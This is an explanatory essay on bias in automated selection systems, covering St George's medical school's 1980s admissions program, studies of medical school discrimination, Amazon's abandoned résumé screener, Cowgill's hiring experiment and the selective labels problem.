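Franglen wanted to save that time and make the selection more consistent. According to an official report quoted in *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), he watched the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program to "mimic the judgements of the selectors". He took account of everything the selectors treated as relevant, not only academic results. The program was a model of the judge, fitted by repeated adjustment, with the selectors'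 gradings as the labels.

In 1979, the program and the human assessors both graded that year's applicants. Their grades matched 90 to 95 percent of the time, and the school's administrators took this as proof that the program could replace the assessors.

Accounts differ on who knew what at the time. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school who wrote about the episode more than thirty years later, says that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong. IEEE Spectrum describes a review some years later, after staff became concerned about the lack of diversity among successful applicants. The reviewers noticed that name and place of birth affected the score, and Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference. But according to *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995), the school later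 said it had no idea that the program took account of race.

In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator who operated the program, warned internally that it discriminated. Collier quotes a confidential memo in which Evans's manager said that such matters "should be kept confidential", partly so that Collier, who had worked on racial discrimination for years, would not hear of them.

### From 19 to 37

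Collier had noticed a handwritten number on the forms of the applicants he interviewed, and wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school selected students. In November 1986 he happened to pass an open door while Evans was entering applications. The screen had fields for each applicant's sex and ethnicity. Collier asked Evans to enter the current applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. Evans then changed only those two entries, to female and non-Caucasian, and the score became 37. Higher scores were worse, and Evans explained that the school would interview an applicant with the first score and reject one with the second.

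The application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. IEEE Spectrum reports that applicants could lose 15 points for a non-European name and that women lost three points on average. It describes these penalties as deductions, but Collier's account implies that the program added the points. The two penalties total 18 points, which is the difference Collier saw.

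Collier changed the applicant's sex and ethnicity and kept the rest of the case the same, so any change in the score must have come from those two changes. This kind of test doesn't require knowing the right answer, so Collier could show that sex and ethnicity affected the score without knowing whether the applicant would have made a good doctor.

Economists have used the same idea to test employers. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) cites a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan in which résumés with the names Emily or Greg received 50 percent more callbacks than identical résumés with the names Lakisha or Jamal. Experimenters have to send many résumés because employers' decisions also vary for unrelated reasons. A program with fixed rules gives the same score every time, so Collier needed only one application. The 2026 study applies the test to language models that recommend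 physicians, varying a physician's name while keeping ratings and other signs of reputation the same. According to the paper, a model might copy human discrimination, ignore the names, or overcorrect in favour of the group that people discriminate against.

The test detects only the direct effect of the input that changes. If Franglen's program had also penalised something correlated with ethnicity, such as having attended a particular school, changing the ethnicity entry would not have removed that penalty.

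### The Commission's findings

Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's Race Relations Act 1976. In findings published on 25 February 1988, the Commission concluded that the school had used the program to discriminate illegally. Four days later, a government minister told Parliament that the school accepted that the allegations were proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard 1988, the parliamentary record).

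In a *British Medical Journal* editorial, *A blot on the profession*, Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote that as many as 60 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or race. Younge gives the same figure for a single year and counts only non-Caucasian applicants. Accounts also differ on the size of the pool. IEEE Spectrum gives 2,500 applicants a year. Lowry and Macpherson give 2,000 at one point and about 12 for each of 150 places at another, which makes 1,800. Sixty applicants would be between 2.4 and 3.3 percent of the pool.

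The Commission could have served a formal notice ordering the school to stop discriminating, but chose not to. The school tried to contact people who might have suffered and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

### What 90 to 95 percent agreement could show

Lowry and Macpherson describe the 1979 result as a "90-95% correlation" with the panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum describes it in one passage as the program agreeing with the panel 90 to 95 percent of the time, and in another as a correlation. Agreement and correlation are different measurements. If the program had graded every applicant more harshly than the panel by the same amount, the correlation would have been perfect, but the two might still have disagreed about whether to interview many of the applicants.

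Suppose the 90 to 95 percent figure was the rate at which the program and the panel agreed on whom to interview, and the panel chose 500 of 2,000 applicants. A program that rejected everybody would have agreed with the panel on 75 percent of them. At 90 to 95 percent agreement, the program and the panel would have differed on 100 to 200 applicants. If both chose 500, half of those applicants would have been chosen by the panel and rejected by the program, which is 50 to 100 people, or 10 to 20 percent of the panel's choices.

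If the panel's own bias had denied 60 applicants an interview and given their places to 60 others, a program that ignored sex and race but otherwise copied the panel perfectly would have disagreed with it on those 120 people. Its agreement with the panel would have been 94 percent, within the range that Franglen reported for the biased program, so the school could not have used the overall agreement rate to tell whether its program was biased.

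Discrimination could also raise the program's score on this test. If an unbiased version of Franglen's program had also disagreed with the panel on 100 other applicants, agreement would have been 89 percent. Adding penalties that matched the panel's bias against women and people with non-European names would have raised it to 95 percent. Anyone adjusting the program to match the panel would therefore have had a reason to add those penalties.

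If the figure was instead a correlation, *R*ₛ in the lens model was between 0.90 and 0.95, and the school had little to gain from consistency. Franglen's program may still have saved many hours of reading. If the program was roughly a weighted sum and the panel's departures from it were random, the panel's validity would already have been 90 to 95 percent of the program's. For example, if the program's scores had correlated with later performance at 0.30, the panel's would have correlated at 0.27 or more.

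Neither reading of the figure shows whether the panel was choosing people who would become good doctors. The accounts by Lowry and Macpherson, Collier, IEEE Spectrum, Younge, and Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius mention no comparison of the program's scores with students' later exam results or their work as doctors. The school could not have made one in 1979, because the applicants had not yet started the course. By the mid-1980s it could have compared scores with exam results for the students it had admitted, but not for the applicants it had turned away.

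### Whether the program added bias

Lowry and Macpherson argued from the 90 to 95 percent match that the program added no bias of its own and only reproduced the selectors' bias. The match alone can't support that conclusion. Even at 95 percent agreement, the 50 people whom the program rejected but the panel would have interviewed could all have been women or people with non-European names. The school needed to compare the program's decisions with the panel's separately for each group.

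The way Franglen built the program is better evidence for the same view. He derived the penalties from the selectors' past decisions, and the Commission concluded that the program had "replicated the discrimination that was already being practised by the selectors". So the program was probably about as biased as the selectors on average, although, like any fixed formula, it also penalised applicants whom a fair-minded assessor would have treated well. It would have kept doing so even if the prejudiced assessors had retired or changed their minds, unless somebody had rewritten the rules.

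### Why the school still had more minority students than most

About 12 percent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson say that St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. They found this worrying because it raised the question of what the other schools were doing.

Part of the explanation is that the program controlled only one route into the school. In Britain, universities fill places that are still empty in August through clearing, after applicants have received their final school exam results (A-levels). St George's used clearing to admit applicants who had the grades. Younge reports that 37 percent of the school's non-Caucasian students had entered this way, compared with 11 percent of its Caucasian students.

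The make-up of a student body also depends on who applies. A school that attracts many minority applicants can discriminate against them and still admit more than a school that attracts few. Lowry and Macpherson point out that nobody could check this at the time, because application forms did not record race. Burke and Collier's earlier research had compared the proportions of women and minority students at different London schools. McManus (1998), in *The selection of medical students at British universities in 1996 and 1997*, criticises this method because it compared the schools' students without comparing their applicants.

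### Selection at schools that had no program

McManus, a psychologist, spent years trying to establish whether other medical schools discriminated. At St George's, he writes, the accusation was "readily proven" because the selection process was set out in a computer program, where an investigator could read the penalties. At the other schools, the rules existed only in the habits of the people who read the application forms, so he had to infer them from thousands of outcomes.

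McManus and Peter Richards, the dean of another London medical school, began by following people who had applied for entry in 1981. *Audit of admission to medical school* (1984) found that sex did not predict acceptance after allowing for academic and other factors. When the two researchers later sorted the same applicants by surname, those with non-European names appeared to be at a disadvantage. At every level of A-level achievement, non-white applicants for 1986 were less likely to get in than white applicants. McManus called this "disadvantage" and did not claim to have proved discrimination, because the groups might have differed in something the study had not measured, such as motivation.

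McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) addressed that doubt in a larger study, *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, which followed 6,901 people who had applied in 1990 to the 28 British medical schools. After allowing for qualifications and some other factors, minority applicants were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted (95 percent confidence interval 1.19 to 1.74). A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did. Once surname was taken into account, being born in Britain or speaking English as a first language made no difference. Minority applicants did significantly worse at 12 of the 28 schools.

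McManus argues that these details point to discrimination, and the selectors seem to have been reacting to applicants' surnames. If minority applicants had been less motivated, their ethnicity should have predicted rejection better than their surname, and they should have done worse wherever they applied.

The researchers also found that this happened when selectors considered predicted A-level grades. Schools relied on teachers' predictions because most applicants had not yet taken the exams, and selectors gave non-white applicants less credit for the same predictions. A flat penalty like the one at St George's would have reproduced this only roughly. McManus and Richards (1995) report in *Skewed selection needs rethink* that non-white applicants nationally were also less likely to be accepted through clearing, so it did not compensate as it had at St George's. They proposed removing names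 from the forms and selecting students after the exams.

Even with this much data, researchers disagreed about which schools were at fault. A team led by Esmail analysed applicants for 1992 and published a list of schools that it said discriminated, but the list had little in common with McManus's results for 1991. McManus thought Esmail's team had made errors, such as failing to allow properly for A-level grades. His own 1991 results matched the pattern he found in 1996 and 1997. By those later years, women were no longer disadvantaged, but men were disadvantaged at nearly half of the schools, and minority applicants were still disadvantaged at some.

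### A useless rule and an unlawful one

The penalties at St George's broke the law. Determining whether they also made the school worse at predicting who would be a good doctor requires separate evidence about how students turn out.

The best evidence from the period is McManus and Richards (1986), *Prospective survey of performance of medical students during preclinical years*, which followed successful applicants for 1981 across Britain and compared what was known about them at selection with their exam results over the first two years. Ethnic origin, judged by surname, did not predict success or failure. Women did slightly better than men with similar grades and backgrounds. On this measure, the program's penalty for non-European names did not help select better students, and its penalty for women favoured men who did slightly worse than comparable women.

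This study has a selective labels problem, because it could not include people whom every school rejected. If schools held applicants with non-European names to a higher standard, those who got in may have been unusually strong for their group, which could hide a difference between the groups in the full applicant pool. McManus and Richards also acknowledge that preclinical exams might not predict much about a student's later work as a doctor.

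People who defended the selectors' preferences usually had some criterion in mind. Lowry and Macpherson considered the argument that some overseas doctors spoke English too poorly to practise. They replied that a foreign name is an inefficient way to detect poor English, and that the St George's applicants, who had all used the national form, would have spoken it well. They accepted that women were more likely to want time off for family reasons, but thought the health service should provide childcare.

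Under the Race Relations Act, a school could not treat an applicant less favourably because of race, even if race did predict something the school cared about. MDDUS's *Ethnic minority trainees 'underperforming'* reports on a later review, led by Katherine Woolf of University College London, which found that non-white candidates were nearly three times more likely than white candidates to fail in studies that recorded a pass or a fail. A system trained on exam results could therefore learn to penalise non-white applicants and appear more accurate for doing so. That penalty would still have been unlawful at St George's. The gap also does not show that those candidates made worse doctors, since Woolf did not expect it to have a single cause.

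Other rules are lawful but may be useless. McManus and Richards found in 1995 that applicants who applied on 1 October were 3.4 times more likely to be accepted than equally qualified applicants who applied on 15 December, because schools had filled many of their places by then. Both groups had met the deadline. A program that copied these decisions would have favored early applicants.

Removing the penalties from Franglen's program would have fixed the legal problem but would not have made the rest of the formula valid. In the 1986 study, the six best predictors of preclinical performance, including exam grades and whether the student had taken biology, together accounted for only 14 percent of the variation among students.

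## Two résumé screeners: Amazon's tool and a field experiment

Geoffrey Franglen wrote the St George's rules by hand, but later developers used machine learning to find patterns in thousands of old job applications. Amazon built a résumé screener this way, found that it marked down women, and eventually abandoned it. At another large company, an economist tested a similar screener against the company's own recruiters, and it found good engineers whom the recruiters would have rejected. Both systems learned from past applications, so biased history alone does not determine whether a system will repeat the bias. That depends largely on what outcome the system is trained to predict and how consistently the recruiters applied their preferences.

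### Amazon's abandoned tool

Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, first reported on the tool for Reuters, citing five people who knew the project and spoke anonymously. Amazon began the work in 2014 with a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people. They wanted software that could search the web for promising candidates and rate them from one to five stars. One source said that managers hoped to put in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people. The team built 500 models, each for a particular job type and location, which looked for about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

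The models learned from résumés sent to Amazon over ten years, mostly by men. By 2015 the company realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical staff were not gender-neutral. The models gave lower scores to résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common technical skills, such as writing in various programming languages, and more weight to verbs that male engineers used more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

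Amazon edited the models so that "women's" and the other terms it had identified no longer affected the score. But Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. As the verbs show, a model can favour men by favouring the words men tend to use, even if nothing on the résumé mentions sex.

The tool also had a more basic fault, as it often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and its results were close to random. Executives lost hope, and Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

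Some retellings go further than Dastin's report. People Matters' *Amazon scraps AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* says the tool rejected women, but Dastin reports only lower scores and identifies no one who lost a job because of them. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool that discriminated* says Amazon gave up the tool because it could not rule out new forms of discrimination. Dastin's sources did have that worry about the edits, but they linked the shutdown to the nearly random results and the executives' loss of hope.

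In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that a tool like this is almost certain to reproduce the make-up of the existing workforce. Goodman presumes that few of Amazon's engineers had attended the two women's colleges. But Dastin describes the training data as applicants' résumés, and doesn't say whether the models treated the people Amazon hired differently from those it rejected.

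### The unknown label

Dastin doesn't say what the models were trained to predict. They could have predicted whether Amazon hired an applicant, or how well the people it hired later performed. They might also have predicted no outcome, and instead scored each new résumé by how closely it resembled the old ones.

These possibilities explain the penalty differently. Suppose that 9,000 men and 1,000 women had applied, equally qualified, and that Amazon had hired 10 percent of each group. In a model that predicted hiring, there would be no basis for marking women down, even though fewer had applied, because the hiring rate was the same for both sexes. A model that scored résumés by their resemblance to those of past hires would mark women down, because 900 of the 1,000 people hired were men.

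If the label was whether an applicant was hired, the penalty suggests that Amazon had hired people with "women's" on their résumés less often than similar applicants. If the models measured resemblance, the penalty could have arisen even if the recruiters had been fair. If the label was a performance rating, the penalty may have come from supervisors' opinions.

Chance may also have affected the tool's recommendations. Dividing the data among 500 models leaves fewer résumés for each, and among 50,000 terms, some will correlate with success by coincidence. Dawes had the same problem on a much smaller scale when he fitted regression weights to data from a few students. Such coincidences would help explain why the tool recommended unqualified people, although Dastin's sources blamed unspecified problems with the data.

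Amazon's tool is weaker evidence about copying than the program at St George's, because Dastin doesn't report how often the tool agreed with Amazon's recruiters or whether the recruiters would have chosen more women than it did.

### A field experiment with software engineers

Bo Cowgill, an economist then at Columbia University, studied a screener that had a clear label and whose choices he could compare with recruiters' choices. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill 2020) describes applications for one job, software engineer, at one site of a large multinational company. Recruiters read each application and decided whom to interview. Applicants who did well in a phone interview then met several of the company's engineers or other staff, who mostly chose their own questions. The company made an offer to everyone who passed, so applicants were not competing for a fixed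 number of places.

The company's programmers trained the screener on four years of applications for the job, each labeled by whether the applicant had received an offer. Applicants got an offer only if a recruiter chose them and they then passed the interviews, so the label combined two human judgments. Applicants who were never interviewed also got the same label as those who failed their interviews.

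The screener used the applicant's education, past employers and listed skills, along with counts of the other words on the résumé. That came to more than a million variables for each application, most of which the software discarded. Systems of this kind generally leave out names and demographic data. The recruiters could see all the information the screener had about an applicant.

Over roughly a year, the screener scored about 40,000 new applicants and estimated that about 800 of them had at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. The company chose that cutoff partly because it could not spare staff for many more interviews. A random draw split the 800 in half. Everyone in one half automatically got an interview. Recruiters reviewed the other half as usual, along with everyone below the cutoff, without seeing which applicants the screener had approved. The interviewers did not know about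 the experiment. This design could give interviews to applicants whom recruiters would have rejected, without preventing recruiters from interviewing anyone they chose.

When the recruiters decided, they interviewed about half of the people the screener had approved. Automatic interviews raised that share by 30 percentage points, and the remaining 20 percent had withdrawn, usually because they had taken another job. The extra 30 percent, whom Cowgill calls marginal candidates, were people the screener approved but the recruiters would not have interviewed.

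Cowgill calculated how often they passed by dividing the increase in offers by the increase in interviews. The result was 37 percent, which implies that automatic interviews raised the share of people who got an offer by about 11 percentage points (0.37 × 30). This method works because the random draw made the two halves differ only in the automatic interviews.

Cowgill reports that the marginal candidates were 14 percent more likely to pass than candidates both the screener and the recruiters chose. They were also 18 percent more likely to accept an offer and 12 percent less likely to show signs of having a competing offer. Those who joined the company were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. The gains came from people the recruiters tended not to choose, such as graduates of less prestigious colleges and applicants with no referral or previous experience. The screener also increased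 the hiring of women and racial minorities.

The interview result shows that the screener predicted the opinions of the company's interviewers well, as its programmers had trained it to do. Productivity is a more independent test. Cowgill measured it by the lines of code each engineer added or deleted per day. A good programmer may solve a problem in fewer lines, but the company did not reward engineers for volume, and colleagues reviewed every change.

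The productivity result also depends on few people. If 400 applicants got automatic interviews, about 120 were marginal candidates. At a pass rate of 37 percent, about 44 of those would have received offers, and at the 87 percent acceptance rate Cowgill reports, about 39 would have joined.

The study is still an unfinished working paper. The March 2020 draft has the placeholder "X%" where some of the comparisons should be, and it gives the increase in acceptance as 18 percent in the abstract but about 15 percent in the results. Cowgill's May CV (2026) does not list it among publications, papers under review or work in progress. The randomized design is strong, but readers cannot check the exact size of the effects.

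### How inconsistent recruiters can help a system learn

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines* (Cowgill, 2019) uses a simple mathematical model to show when a system trained on biased decisions will reduce the bias rather than repeat it. The recruiters' decisions must be noisy, meaning inconsistent enough that they sometimes choose people they are biased against, because the records then include how those people did.

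Suppose recruiters compare two applicants at a time, one from a local college and one from a famous university, and interview one of them. Local graduates pass the interview with probability *p*₁, and graduates of the famous university pass with a lower probability, *p*₀. The recruiters are biased towards the famous university, but their moods and other irrelevant influences vary, so they still choose the local graduate with probability *q*, which is at most one half.

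The system's training data show each applicant's college and whether the applicant got an offer. A local graduate got an offer only if the recruiters chose them, with probability *q*, and they then passed, with probability *p*₁. The share of local graduates with offers is therefore *q* *p*₁. For the famous university, it is (1 − *q*) *p*₀. The system always selects from the group with the larger share, so it selects local graduates if

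*q* *p*₁ > (1 − *q*) *p*₀,

which rearranges to

*q* > *p*₀ / (*p*₀ + *p*₁).

If local graduates pass 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent, the threshold is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6), or 0.4. Suppose the recruiters choose the local graduate in 30 percent of pairs. Then 18 percent of local graduates have offers (0.3 × 0.6), compared with 28 percent of the others (0.7 × 0.4), so the system always selects the graduate of the famous university. 40 percent of its choices pass, compared with 46 percent of the recruiters' choices (0.18 + 0.28), so the company has made its hiring worse.

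If the recruiters choose the local graduate in 45 percent of pairs, 27 percent of local graduates and 22 percent of the others get offers. The system now selects the local graduate every time, and 60 percent of its choices pass, compared with 49 percent of the recruiters'.

| How often recruiters choose the local graduate (*q*) | Share with offers: local / famous | Group the system selects | System's choices that pass | Recruiters' choices that pass | Agreement between system and recruiters |
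|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% / 40% | Famous | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| 30% | 18% / 28% | Famous | 40% | 46% | 70% |
| 39% | 23.4% / 24.4% | Famous | 40% | 47.8% | 61% |
| 45% | 27% / 22% | Local | 60% | 49% | 45% |
| 50% | 30% / 20% | Local | 60% | 50% | 50% |

Below the threshold, the recruiters' inconsistency did some good because it was the only reason local graduates got interviews. The system removes that inconsistency. Goldberg's models improved on most of his clinicians by removing noise, but those clinicians' policies had some validity. The recruiters' policy is negatively related to the criterion (*G* is negative in the lens model equation), so applying it more consistently lowers accuracy.

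The threshold falls as the difference in ability between the groups grows, which makes the bias easier to correct. If local graduates passed 90 percent of the time and the others 10 percent, the recruiters would need to choose local graduates in only a little over 10 percent of pairs. Cowgill also writes that stronger bias takes less noise to correct, but the equations do not support this. Stronger bias lowers *q*, so more noise is needed to bring it above the threshold.

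### The label changes the threshold

The threshold depends partly on the company's choice of label. Suppose the company had trained the system on the recruiters' choices instead of on offers, as the insurance company in the first section did with its committee's votes. The system would compare *q* with 1 − *q* and select the famous university whenever *q* was below one half. If *q* were 45 percent, this system would repeat the bias in every case, while one trained on offers would correct it. This is because offers, unlike the recruiters' choices, contain some information about how people performed in the interviews.

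With a better label, the system would need less noise in the recruiters' decisions. If the company recorded whom it had interviewed, it could compare pass rates among those candidates alone. Even if the recruiters chose local graduates in only 30 percent of pairs, the company would find that 60 percent of the local graduates they interviewed had passed, compared with 40 percent of the others. With enough data, this would work for any *q* above zero. The system in Cowgill's model fails at 30 percent because its label counts as failures the 70 percent of local graduates whom nobody interviewed.

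But noise in the recruiters' choices can't correct a bias that the interviewers share. Suppose the interviewers wrongly fail one in three of the local graduates who deserve to pass. The recorded pass rate for local graduates then falls from 60 to 40 percent, the same as for the famous university. If the interviewers are any harsher on local graduates, the system will select graduates of the famous university even if the recruiters choose at random. The experiment's label has this weakness because offers depended on the interviewers' opinions.

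Even a system above the threshold reproduces part of the bias. When *q* is 0.45, local graduates appear to be about 1.2 times as likely to succeed (27 ÷ 22), but the true figure is 1.5. This makes no difference in the model, where the system uses only the college. A real screener also uses experience and skills, so it would still reject some local graduates who were slightly better than their rivals.

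### Experts, good fit and negative weights

According to Cowgill, it can be a mistake to train a system on the decisions of a company's most experienced staff, as companies often prefer to do. Experts tend to be more consistent than novices, but Cowgill cites Danielle Li's study of evaluation at the US National Institutes of Health as evidence that they can also be more biased in favour of their own area. If experts never choose a local graduate, the records can't show whether any local graduate would have passed. Changing the label or the method of analysis cannot recover that information. Novices might make worse choices on average and still leave more useful records.

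This applies only to experts who are consistent and wrong. If the recruiters had no bias, they would already usually choose local graduates, and a system trained on their decisions would improve slightly on their choices by removing the remaining noise.

A close match with past decisions can also be a bad sign. In the table, the system that makes hiring worse matches the recruiters' choices on 70 percent of pairs when *q* is 0.30, while the system that improves hiring matches them on only 45 percent when *q* is 0.45. A buyer comparing these rates would prefer the harmful system, and testing it on more decisions by the same recruiters would not reveal the problem. Cowgill warns that engineers who avoid tasks where their models fit poorly will avoid the tasks where they could do most to reduce bias.

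Cowgill's third warning is that inspecting a system's weights can mislead people about whom it harms. Suppose that 1,000 local graduates apply and that recruiters would interview 50 of them. A system that subtracts points for a local college might still select 100 for interviews, if the recruiters' own penalty is larger. An inspector who looked only at the negative weight would conclude that the system harmed local graduates, even though it doubled their chances of an interview.

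Cowgill reports that weights and effects often had opposite signs in the experiment, but the draft's section on this is only a heading. The proof in the 2019 paper doesn't contain an example either, because in both of its cases the group with the negative weight loses and the group with the positive weight gains. An example like the one above requires a system that uses several facts about each applicant, so that some local graduates can make up for the penalty.

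The penalty on the word "women's" does not show whether Amazon's tool would have recommended fewer women than the recruiters chose, because Dastin does not report a comparison with the recruiters. A penalty may be unlawful even if it is smaller than the one people apply.

### Whether the noise is random

The model assumes that the recruiters' departures from their bias are unrelated to the applicants' ability. This holds if a recruiter chooses a local graduate because the weather is good, but not if the recruiter does so because the applicant has built an impressive piece of software that the training data omit.

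The difference can reverse the result. Suppose there are 100 pairs of applicants, each with a local graduate and a graduate of the famous university, and 45 of the local graduates have an impressive project that the data do not record. The recruiters choose those 45, and 27 of them pass. In the other 55 pairs, the recruiters choose the graduate of the famous university, and 22 of those pass. The local graduates in these 55 pairs are much weaker, and only eight of them would pass.

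The system receives the same data as before, with offers for 27 percent of local graduates and 22 percent of the others. It again selects only local graduates, but now just 35 percent of them pass (27 + 8 out of 100), compared with 49 percent of the recruiters' choices. The same records can therefore lead to a large improvement or a large loss, depending on why the recruiters made their exceptions. The system would make the same mistake if it counted only the people the recruiters interviewed.

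The assumption is more plausible for résumés than for interviews, because the recruiters and the screener had the same document. But the recruiters could look up an unfamiliar college or ask a friend about it, and they could understand a project description that the screener reduced to word counts.

Cowgill's experiment partly tests whether the recruiters had good reasons for rejecting people that the screener missed. If they had, the candidates whom only the screener chose should have done badly in their interviews. Instead, they passed more often than the candidates whom both had chosen. So among applicants the screener scored highly, the recruiters' rejections do not seem to have reflected useful information that the screener lacked.

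The recruiters also rated the candidates who got automatic interviews. Their ratings partly predicted who would pass, but added nothing once Cowgill accounted for the screener's score. The recruiters knew that the screener had approved these candidates, so their ratings were not fully independent. Among candidates who had not withdrawn, recruiters agreed with the screener about 85 percent of the time when they knew its decision and 60 percent when they did not.

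It is also odd that the ratings were useful at all on their own, since the applicants recruiters would have rejected passed more often than those they would have chosen. The draft does not explain this. Both tests cover only the 800 applicants above the cutoff, about 2 percent of the total. Recruiters may have had better reasons for their decisions about the other 39,200.

The tests also do not show that noise allowed the screener to improve on the recruiters. Cowgill writes that the largest gains came from candidates whom recruiters rarely chose but judged inconsistently, as the model predicts, but the draft's "Role of Noise" section is empty. Cowgill also found that a simple linear formula could recover 70 to 90 percent of the productivity gain, and that the recruiters' main fault was giving the wrong weight to a few variables. This resembles Dawes's findings about the Oregon admissions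 committee. Past inconsistency may have helped the screener find better weights, but the reported results do not establish how much.

Before it builds a system, a company can measure how often its recruiters disagree about the same applications. Cowgill, following Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, calls this a noise audit. It shows how much noise there is, but not whether the noise is random. To test that, the company could assign applications to recruiters at random and compare recruiters who often choose local graduates with those who rarely do. If the local graduates chosen by the strict recruiters pass much more often than those chosen by the lenient ones, the strict recruiters are probably noticing something useful about the applicants, and the data will make local graduates as a group look better than they are.

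Once the company relies on the system, its new records contain no accidental exceptions from which a later version could learn, because the system always makes the same choice about the same résumé. If the system has wrongly excluded a group, or if the applicants change, the company will find out only if it deliberately interviews some of the people the system would reject.

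## Learning about applicants whom nobody interviewed

Most hiring records, like the data from the Oregon admissions study, show results only for the people who were chosen, so the company can't check its rejections. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. It affects any system trained on such records and the usual test of that system. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a test on the available data measures error only among people whom earlier decision-makers let through. A bank, for example, never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid a loan.

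### A system that is right about past interviewees

Suppose the insurance company receives 1,000 applications, 800 from people who have worked in insurance and 200 from people who have not. The recruiters have time for 200 interviews. They interview 180 people with experience, and half of them pass. They also interview 20 people without experience who wrote excellent cover letters, and 16 of them pass. The company's database does not include the cover letters.

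A system trained on these results estimates that people with experience pass 50 percent of the time and people without it 80 percent. Both estimates will prove accurate if the company checks them against other past interviews, because the recruiters chose those interviewees in the same way. But if the system fills the 200 places itself, it will give them all to people without experience. If only 10 percent of those with ordinary cover letters would pass, the company will get 34 passes (16 + 18), compared with 106 when the recruiters chose.

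The company can't work out the figure of 34 from its records, because nobody interviewed the other 180 people. It knows only that between 16 and 196 of the system's choices would pass.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) describes the same difficulty at a small-loans company. The company could check the system's decision when it would have refused a loan that an officer made, because the officers had recorded the repayments. It had no repayment data for loans that the system would have approved but an officer refused. Without further assumptions, the range of possible results widens in proportion to the share of such cases.

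Differences between decision-makers can partly make up for the missing outcomes. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) covers 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City, where judges decide who waits for trial in jail. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. But chance largely determines which judge hears a case, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers could therefore start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, since they knew how those defendants behaved, and ask which of them a stricter judge should have jailed first.

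Judges in the second most lenient fifth jailed more defendants than judges in the most lenient fifth. They could have drawn all of these additional defendants from the riskiest 12 percent, as ranked by a system that predicted failure to appear in court, but only a third came from that group. This comparison works because it only considers making decisions stricter. A hiring system that finds good people whom recruiters overlooked has to be more lenient about some applicants, so it is harder to test.

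### Three ways to choose interviewees

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied this harder case with records from a large American company. The company received 88,666 applications for jobs in business analysis, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Its recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants on the résumé alone. Interviewers assessed the rest, and a hiring team voted on who should get an offer. The company hired about 10 percent of interviewees.

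The label was whether an applicant took a job at the company after an interview. Li and colleagues trained their systems only on interviewees, since nobody else had this label. They rejected two common alternatives, which are to predict the recruiters' choices or to count everyone without an interview as a failure, as the screener in Cowgill's experiment did. Both alternatives treat a recruiter's rejection as evidence that the applicant was weak.

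The researchers compared three systems, although only a 2020 draft includes all of them:

- **The fixed system** learned from applications in 2016 and 2017 and never changed.
- **The updating system** started with the same data, but the researchers retrained it after every 100 new applicants, adding the results of those it had selected.
- **The exploring system** also updated, but it gave extra points to applicants whose prospects were uncertain.

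The exploring system treats hiring as a *bandit problem*, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler can keep playing the machine that has paid best so far, or try another in case it pays better. The fixed and updating systems always select whoever looks best on the current data.

### The bonus for uncertainty

The exploring system scores an applicant by the rule

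score = *p̂* + *α* √((*x* − *x̄*)′ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*)).

Here *p̂* is the estimated chance that the company would hire the applicant after an interview. The rest is the *exploration bonus*. The applicant's education, work history and other details, written as numbers, make up *x*, and *x̄* is the average. *V* measures how much these details varied among the people in the training data. The formula in effect divides by *V*, so the largest bonuses go to applicants who are unusual in ways that earlier interviewees were not. The researchers set *α*, the weight on the bonus, to 1.96, the multiplier that statisticians use for a 95 percent confidence interval, so the score is roughly the most optimistic estimate that the data allow.

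If the only recorded detail is whether someone belongs to a rare group, the square root is about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of people from that group already in the data. It is 0.5 after four interviews and 0.1 after 100, so the bonus shrinks as more people from the group are interviewed.

An example from the 2020 draft shows what the bonus can correct. The company would hire 40 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B, and an interview is worth its cost if the chance of a hire is above 50 percent. By bad luck, the records contain two people from group A, both hired, and one from group B, not hired. The fixed system estimates 100 percent for A and zero for B, so it only ever interviews group A. The updating system also interviews only group A, until its estimate for A drops below 50 percent. It then selects nobody, because it has never interviewed anyone from group B and its estimate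 for B is still zero.

Under the rule above, group B's bonus is 1.96 × 0.82, or 1.6, which raises its score well over 0.5 even though its estimate is zero. The exploring system therefore interviews people from both groups and eventually finds that B is better. The bonus is designed to give overlooked applicants the chance that Cowgill's recruiters gave them by accident.

### What the systems selected

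The researchers applied the systems to 39,947 applications from 2018 and early 2019. Each system selected as many people as the recruiters had interviewed. *Hiring yield* is the share of selected applicants whom the company would hire. For the systems, this share is an estimate.

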